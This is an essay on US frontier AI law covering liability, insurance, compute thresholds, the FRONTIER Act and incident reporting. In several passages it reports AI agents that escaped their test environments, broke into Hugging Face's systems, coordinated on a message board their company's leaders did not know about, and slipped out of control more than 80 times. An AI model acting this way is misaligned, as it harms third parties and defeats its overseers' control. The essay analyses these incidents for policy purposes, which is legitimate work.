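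It is less clear how far the First Amendment protects what a model says. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question. Even if courts protect a model's answers, a rule against step-by-step help with a nerve agent would be much easier to defend than one requiring political neutrality. Trump's order on "woke AI" partly avoids the problem by applying only to models the government buys, since a buyer can choose what it pays for.

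The First Amendment may not protect publishing a model's weights. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Nobody can read weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a text.

Courts are more likely to uphold disclosure rules that require facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it thought the requirement forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

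A duty to report that a model escaped from a test looks like the first kind. A duty to publish the company's view of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable is closer to the second, and a developer challenging a safety framework law would probably target that duty first. xAI has already sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continued. Confidential reports to a regulator would probably raise fewer objections than public ones, but the public would learn less from them.

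### Safeguards against both dangers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows several protections from the regulation of banks. Others come from Bullock's analysis of the draft federal bill and from Anthropic's response to the Fable order. The main proposals are:

- **Duties that grow with the developer.** Mehta would put the heaviest requirements on the companies whose failure would do the most damage and spare small and open-source projects, which limits the use of compliance costs against rivals.
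- **Recusal.** In his plan, government evaluators, outside experts and rotating company staff would together respond to reports of danger, but the company that submitted a report would not control the response.
- **A public yardstick.** The regulator would have to respond publicly to a standard measure of how fast AI was advancing when it tightened or relaxed controls. It could still depart from the measure, but everyone would see that it had.
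- **Expertise inside government.** Bullock wants the government to start building technical staff now, since it can't do so in a few days once a crisis begins. Officials with their own experts would depend less on the companies' drafts.
- **Conflict-of-interest rules for auditors.** The draft federal bill would require these, along with disclosure of who pays the auditors.
- **Legal limits on orders.** A statute would set the grounds and procedure for blocking a model, so that a company could challenge an order that went beyond them.

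Some of these protections work against each other. A regulator that keeps its distance from the companies will know less about their models, and so may make more mistakes when it blocks one. Appeals protect a company from a vindictive official, but a company with billions of dollars can also use them to delay a justified order for years. The courts could limit the harm from such delays by letting an urgent order stay in force for a few weeks while they hear the appeal. If the government then failed to produce its evidence, the order would lapse.

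## Whether lawsuits and insurance can do the work instead

If government relied mainly on liability, developers would pay for the harm their models cause, and government wouldn't have to write safety rules in advance. LawAI's *AI Governance Under Political Constraints* says one reason to do this is that an industry can capture an agency more easily than it can capture the courts. Congress also wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, and developers' engineers would decide how to prevent accidents. If AI did little damage, developers would pay little.

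The law professor Gabriel Weil is probably the best-known supporter of this approach. He wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) in response to the scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

### What a victim would have to prove

Most American injury law is based on negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so caused the harm. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose better isolation during an AI test would cost $2 million and prevent a 5% chance of $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, which is more than the precaution costs, so a company that skipped it would be negligent under this comparison.

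*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers' lawyers will argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. They might also argue that a criminal who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the victim. The paper proposes allowing that defense only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

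Negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles couldn't recover the income they lost when thousands of residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' own property. A shop that lost sales because an AI agent disabled someone else's servers might be unable to recover its losses for the same reason.

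Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates the rule with a neighbor who keeps a pet tiger and someone blasting with dynamite. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Training a frontier model is uncommon, so a court would mostly have to decide whether enough danger remains after careful work. It might decide that enough remains in a hacking test but not in a customer service chatbot.

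The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal when nobody knows how to make a model safe. A developer that took every known precaution would probably win a negligence case, and the victims would bear the loss. Under strict liability the developer would still have to pay, so it would have a reason to invent better precautions or to wait. Weil helped design bills in New York and Rhode Island that would make developers pay, however careful they were, for some acts by their models that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a human committed them. The developer would be responsible only if neither the user nor any company that modified or deployed the model had intended the act or been negligent, as he and New Jersey Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy explain in an essay for LawAI.

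Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as one bad brake in a batch of good ones. But every copy of a model is the same, so its flaws will usually be design defects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the law on design defects has drifted toward negligence, and a victim now has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For a frontier model, that could mean proving that different training would have prevented the harm, and even the developer may not know whether it would have.

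Several suits over ChatGPT are testing these theories. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states each sued on October 14, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Product liability fits an accident like the Hugging Face break-in less well, because OpenAI had never sold the model mainly responsible for it.

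### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; final version 1984), the economist Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability is appropriate for typical accidents, while large hazards to health or the environment usually call for direct regulation.

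Hayek argued that central planners can't gather all the knowledge spread among individuals. This is a reason to prefer liability, which leaves decisions about precautions to the companies building the systems. But nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit won't make a founder who thinks it is zero spend anything on preventing one.

Whether victims would sue depends on the kind of harm. Investigators can use computer logs to trace a hack to a model, but after an epidemic they might never learn that the attacker had used a chatbot, let alone which one. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that election interference is unlikely to lead to a successful claim, that governments are often immune, and that a judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few American assets. If victims can win one case in four, a developer expects to pay for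 only a quarter of the harm, so courts would have to award four times the damage to give it the right incentive.

Cost doesn't clearly favor either system. Courts act only when someone brings a case, while a regulator has to inspect every year. But lawsuits are expensive once they begin. The US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, estimated that only 53 cents of each dollar spent on the American system for injury claims in 2020 reached the people who brought them. Regulating frontier AI is also unusually cheap, because there are only a few developers to inspect.

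### When the damage is more than the company is worth

The greatest problem for liability is that the company may be unable to pay. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the company could halve that chance by spending $1 billion a year, it would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm annually, so the precaution would be well worth buying for society.

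But the company can't pay more than the $20 billion it has, so halving the chance lowers its expected payments only from $0.2 billion a year to $0.1 billion. Liability gives it far too little reason to spend $1 billion to save $0.1 billion.

That calculation assumes strict liability. A negligence rule would give a company slightly more reason to take the precaution if courts counted it as reasonable care, because a company that took it would then owe nothing. It would save the full $0.2 billion, but that is still only a fifth of what the precaution costs.

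Liability gives the company no incentive to take a precaution that would make the disaster smaller but no less likely. Reducing the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion would be worth $4 billion a year to the public but nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way.

Bigger companies have more to lose. A company worth $200 billion would break even on the original precaution, because halving its chance of losing everything would save it $1 billion a year. Google and Meta are worth much more than that. But much of an AI developer's market value depends on future sales, which the disaster could wipe out before any victims were paid. A large company could also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

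A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that either liability or regulation could be better than the other, but that using both generally works best. A regulator that can't tell which companies are riskier has to set one standard for all of them. Liability then gives the riskier companies a reason to do more than the standard requires. For frontier AI, this supports using regulation to reduce the risk of catastrophes that no company could pay for and leaving most smaller accidents to the courts.

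### Insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance, so that more money would be available to victims. In the example, the company would break even on the precaution if it had $180 billion of insurance on top of its own $20 billion. Taking the precaution would lower its premiums by about $0.9 billion a year, assuming that the insurer noticed the improvement and charged only for the expected loss.

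No insurer is likely to sell one company that much coverage. American nuclear plants are covered by a compulsory system. The operator of each plant buys $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident the operators of all the reactors have to contribute. Together this provides about $16 billion, which is only about 3% of the harm in the example.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that some insurers have overcome this by auditing the companies they insure, charging riskier ones more and paying for safety research. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. He thinks insurers could do the most good with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a company's customers already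 punish it for defective products.

Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear without a law. He wants a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), to cover the major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and have a reason to watch them. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone, because the company would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. His plan would give much of a regulator's power to an insurer owned by the developers, which brings back the problem of capture.

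The market is still far from providing this kind of coverage. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer business policies that excluded AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, less than a thousandth of the harm in the example, and one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower.

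Some insurers cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors. These policies mostly cover smaller failures, which insurers can learn to price from experience, but insurers have no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

### Punitive damages for near misses

A company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay for all the harm it caused. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when they cause a smaller accident that reveals a risk of something much worse.

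Suppose the company in the example also causes a smaller accident, on average, every other year. The catastrophe would cause $480 billion of harm beyond what the company could pay, and a 1% chance of that each year is an expected cost of $4.8 billion a year. Courts could make the company bear this cost by adding $9.6 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. If the $1 billion precaution halved both risks, it would then save the company $2.5 billion a year, exactly what it saves society.

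But if the smaller accident happened only once in ten years, the extra damages would have to be $48 billion, more than twice what the company is worth. So the method needs frequent warnings, and Weil accepts that it fails for disasters that come without any. He also concedes, in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might eliminate the warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore set the damages according to how closely the two risks are connected, which a court would find very hard to estimate.

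The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, Weil's formula would require punitive damages of 192 times that amount. The court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A new statute might help but couldn't override these rulings.

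### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

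Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

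OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). It also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The state's approach avoids some difficulties a private victim would face. Bonta doesn't have to show that any particular person lost money, and he can ask a judge to stop dangerous testing before it does more damage. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents and both OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much larger if it counted every misleading statement that reached the public. California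 won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants by counting more than 200,000 deceptive communications.

The court's orders could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence. A settlement could keep much of that evidence private.

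If Bonta wins, a judge will in effect write safety rules for one company after an accident. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is therefore a reasonable argument for a general law, but a weak defense if the allegations are true. As of early December, the court had not ruled on either claim, and the case could take years. An earlier California nuisance case, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

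### Should following the rules protect a company?

If Congress writes safety rules, it will have to decide whether a developer that follows them can still be sued. Courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care but not as proof. Federal approval has blocked some lawsuits over medical products but not others. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a high-risk device that passed the FDA's full approval process. A year later it let a patient sue over a drug warning that the FDA had approved.

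Supporters of a liability shield say it is unfair for a company that followed every rule to face a jury that already knows how the accident turned out. A shield could also persuade companies to accept closer inspection. A 2025 California bill, S.B. 813, would have given developers certified by a private body some protection from injury suits, but it didn't pass.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media among the technologies that developed under limited liability. But vaccine makers needed the FDA's authorization, and rocket companies need a federal license and insurance, so those two examples support limiting liability in return for strict oversight. Social media is a better precedent for limiting liability without that oversight, though people still argue about whether that was wise.

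The main argument against shielding companies that follow the rules from lawsuits is that they would have no financial reason to do more than the law requires. A developer that discovered a danger the rules didn't cover could ignore it without risking a lawsuit. Victims would also bear their own losses unless the law set up a fund to compensate them.

Compliance with the process rules now before Congress shouldn't be a complete defense, because developers would choose most of their own thresholds. A partial shield makes more sense if an independent verifier has examined a model and found its safeguards adequate. A court could then presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim showed that the developer had hidden a danger or known about one and done nothing. Developers should also stay liable because the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers some immunity, and victims might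 otherwise have nobody to sue.

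## Which developers and models the rules should cover

Lawsuits work worst for the largest disasters, so Congress has the most reason to regulate developers that could cause one. The law could identify those developers by how much computing power they used to train a model, how big they are, what their models can do, or what people use the models for.

### Four possible triggers

Most frontier laws and bills start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. The largest training runs are also so expensive that only a few companies would have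 to comply. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and rules based on it miss dangerous models that took little compute to train.

A test based on company size spares startups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it was aimed at "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Revenue is also easy to check, and a big company can afford an audit. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are, since a lab with rich investors and no customers could build the most dangerous one.

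Of the four triggers, measured capability is the most closely tied to the danger. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews uses this kind of trigger. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the covered models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it, and the tests can miss dangerous abilities. Also, if officials keep updating which models count as "today's", a model as good as the best of 2026 could drop out of coverage by 2028, though a criminal might find it just as useful.

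Rules based on use apply when someone uses a model in a field such as medicine or hiring. They can cover a small model that a hospital uses to set drug doses, which a compute threshold would miss. They are poorly suited to catastrophic risk because criminals won't declare what they use a model for, and because harm can occur before the rules apply. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face before anyone had used the main model commercially.

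### How to estimate training compute

For the main stage of training, engineers use a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

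Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. If the same model used 100 billion parameters for each token, it would need a tenth as many operations and fall far below the threshold.

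The FRONTIER Act also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer rewards good results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither amount reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does, so the bill covers the model. This matters now that leading developers reportedly use more compute after pretraining than during it. The bill doesn't say whether to count abandoned runs, so a developer close to the threshold could argue for leaving them out.

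A general compute threshold can miss specialized biology models. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. President Biden's 2023 order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2 would have exceeded it. The FRONTIER Act has no such threshold and covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so a biology model would probably fall outside the bill however much compute it used.

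### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, from incident reports up to continuous outside verification.

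The table sorts four invented developers. Dogwood distilled its model from the answers of Alder's model, and the two perform equally well.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue, 36 months | AI development spending, 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 × 10²⁶ | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large |
| Birch | 2 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | $3.6 billion | Large |
| Cedar | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |
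| Dogwood | 3 × 10²⁵ | $2.4 billion | $2 billion | Not covered |

The bill doesn't cover Dogwood because it doesn't count the compute used to train the model that Dogwood distilled. Dogwood's revenue and spending would put it in the same tier as Birch, but size matters under the bill only after a company has crossed the compute threshold. If Alder had distilled the smaller model itself, it would still be a frontier developer but wouldn't owe a transparency report for that model.

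Cedar spends more than three times as much as Birch but has fewer duties, because a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. The June draft was even more lenient toward companies like Cedar. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that the draft covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, with a $500 million threshold for the higher of its two tiers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, who founded the research company Safe Superintelligence. The July bill removed the revenue test from the lowest tier, so Cedar would at least have to report serious incidents. The new spending test also catches labs with modest revenue and enormous spending, as the essay says, but only if their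 revenue exceeds $50 million over the three years.

The essay estimates that the top tier includes about five companies. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending, which should stop a large company from hiding its AI work in a small subsidiary. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent company that owns its AI lab directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily fix it.

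### Where others set the threshold

The California, New York and Illinois laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they use revenue only to identify the large developers that have the main duties. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the European Union presumes a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposed the same figure but combined it with a test of company size.

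| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10²⁶ | None for the lowest tier; revenue and spending for the others |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| European Union | Over 10²⁵ | None |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

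Anthropic's proposal would cover all four invented developers. Cedar qualifies because it spends an average of $4 billion a year, and Dogwood because it earns an average of $800 million. Letting developers qualify by either spending or revenue therefore matters as much to coverage as the lower compute threshold. The disadvantage is that the proposal has only one tier, so Birch would have the same basic duties as Alder.

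David Sacks criticized the 10²⁵ threshold on October 17, after a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked. He asked whether that number still marked the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak, mainly because it would make a dangerous model harder to block (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

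Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations is no longer the frontier. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. Startups can also afford that much compute. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million. A threshold of 10²⁵ alone could therefore cover many small companies before long. But very few startups earn $500 million a year or spend $1 billion on research, so a bill with the size tests in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of Silicon Valley.

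### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Meta's total, but V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. V3 was well below the European threshold, which Llama had exceeded by a wide margin.

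Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The plausible range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, but even at 14 months, a fixed compute threshold would be outdated within a few years.

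Developers can also use more compute after training, when the model answers a question. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Repeated attempts suit hacking well because the attacker can easily tell which one worked. Ansari says that repeated attempts or longer reasoning may give a model trained with 10²⁴ operations a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. The European threshold, the threshold in Biden's order and the FRONTIER Act don't count this compute.

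Run-time compute would be hard to count because it depends on how much each customer later decides to spend. Ansari therefore considers training-compute thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but inadequate as the only regulation. Regulators could partly address the problem by testing models with as much run-time compute as a rich attacker could buy.

Distillation is easier to write into a definition. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. A rule like that would cover Dogwood if someone could prove where its training data came from. European law instead counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. That would include the compute used to produce Alder's answers, but not the much larger amount used to train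 Alder's model.

### Who may change the threshold

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but would allow the Under Secretary only to raise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out this limit, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* argues that the Under Secretary should also be able to lower the compute threshold.

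The clause also conflicts with its own requirement that the Under Secretary choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. If those advances made a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would have no power to set the level low enough to cover it.

There are good reasons to let an agency raise the compute threshold. Chips get cheaper, so more companies will cross 10²⁶ operations every year, and some of their models will be ordinary by then. Society may also learn to defend itself against abilities that are dangerous today. The best argument against letting the agency lower the threshold is that it could extend its authority to hundreds of companies without a vote in Congress. A company deciding whether to start an expensive training run also needs to know which rules will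 apply to it.

Congress could meet most of these objections by letting the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold to no less than 10²⁵, and only after giving public notice and publishing evidence that smaller models had become dangerous. It could leave the revenue and spending tests unchanged, so that most small companies would have only the lightest duties. The bill already delays any change until at least 180 days after publication, which would give companies some warning.

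Anthropic wants a government agency to review its proposed criteria at least once a year and may eventually want a threshold based on capability. The European Commission can already raise or lower its compute threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose one. The power to designate individual models is probably the most useful one Congress could add, because it would let officials cover a model like Dogwood's without lowering the threshold for everyone. It would also give officials more discretion, which they could abuse, so companies would need a way to appeal.

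### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from the FRONTIER Act. Publishing the weights of a model that the developer previously offered only through its own servers can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new transparency report. It is harder to decide how the rules should treat people who download the weights.

When a developer fine-tunes a "preceding foundation model", the bill counts the original training run along with the fine-tuning. On one reading, a startup that spent $10,000 adapting a downloaded frontier model would count as having trained a frontier model. Congress probably doesn't intend this. Under the European Commission's clearer 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

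The bill's emergency orders would cover more models than its ordinary duties. An order would cover modified versions of a model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, even if that later model used little compute. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and people who knew about the order and acted together with them. Someone running a downloaded copy independently would probably be free to continue.

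### Foreign developers

The bill applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so it would probably cover a Chinese company that sold access to Americans and had crossed the compute threshold. The bill would be hard to enforce if the company had no American staff or assets. A foreign developer that posted its weights online for free could argue that it wasn't doing business in the United States. An American cloud company that offered that developer's model to customers wouldn't be covered, because it hadn't trained the model.

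Congress could require companies that host open-weight models to take precautions, such as checking large customers' identities, but people with their own chips could still run the models. Strict rules for American open-weight models might also lead users to choose Chinese ones, with little gain in safety. This objection is strongest for models no better than those China has already released. It is weaker for the most capable American models, because delaying their release could give defenders time to repair software before Chinese developers published comparable weights.

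### Models that stay inside the company

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. Large developers would have to send the government summaries, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Outside verification of very large developers would also cover internal use.

Cedar would avoid both requirements because it has no revenue. It wouldn't have to produce a transparency report either, since that is required only when a company deploys a model to others. Cedar could use its model to design a more powerful successor, and then use that one to design another, without telling the government anything unless a serious incident occurred. Its investors might be happy to wait years for revenue if they expected it to reach superintelligence first.

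Amodei's November outline for legislation would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Trahan's planned audits of recursive self-improvement would cover Cedar only if they applied to the lowest tier. A simpler fix would be for the large tier to include any frontier developer that spends $1 billion over 36 months, even if it has sold nothing.

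## Disclosure, incident reports and independent audits

Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would require developers to disclose information but not to change their models. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, report on each new model, tell the government about serious incidents and hire an auditor every year. None of this would stop a release, but customers, investors, courts and officials can act on what they learn, and managers may take more care over decisions they will have to explain. But companies may produce the documents without revealing much.

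### Frameworks and model reports

A published framework lets outsiders see, before anything goes wrong, what a company has promised. If a company promises to halt training when a model passes a named test, people can later check whether the company halted it. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer would have a year after enactment to publish its framework. The developer would then have to review the framework annually and publicly justify any significant change within 30 days.

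The easiest way for a company to meet a disclosure rule without disclosing much is to be vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company can keep its commitment without ever pausing. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Bullock reports that xAI complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

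A frontier developer would have to publish a model report before or when it deploys a new model, giving the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. A report could show that a model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, or that nobody outside the company tested it. But the developer only has to report the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if the framework requires only two easy tests, the report need only cover those. If the report comes out on release day, outsiders can't respond to it before the public has the model.

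The bill forbids knowingly false or misleading statements in model reports. It would be hard to use against a company that searched half-heartedly for a dangerous ability and then truthfully reported that it had found none.

Companies could also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Some redaction is necessary, since a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone make a weapon. But "risk-prevention mechanisms" is a worryingly broad category, because it could cover most of the safeguards a reader would want to judge. The company would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for five years and send the Under Secretary for AI Security a complete copy, so the government would still see anything improperly withheld from the public.

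### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. These incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

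These reports can show officials that several companies have the same problem. For instance, if one developer's agents escape through a flaw in widely used testing software, a prompt report could let the government warn the others, but the bill doesn't require it to. The reports would be confidential, and Congress would get only anonymized, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028.

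The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the deadline depends on whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board, but the company's leaders didn't know about it. If the message board was a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define, and the team's knowledge counts as the company's, the deadline would have passed before the attack began. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, the deadline might not have come until after OpenAI had told the public. Counting only the leaders' knowledge would also reward companies for keeping bad news from their executives.

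Under the bill, large developers would send the government a summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months. This would give officials some view of models that the public may not know exist. But three months is a long time when an attack can be over in six days. The bill also doesn't specify what the underlying assessment must examine, so a company could send four summaries a year and tell officials little of use.

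The penalty for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. A full year of violation could cost $365 million, which is less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could also ask a court to order compliance, which the largest companies may fear more than the fine.

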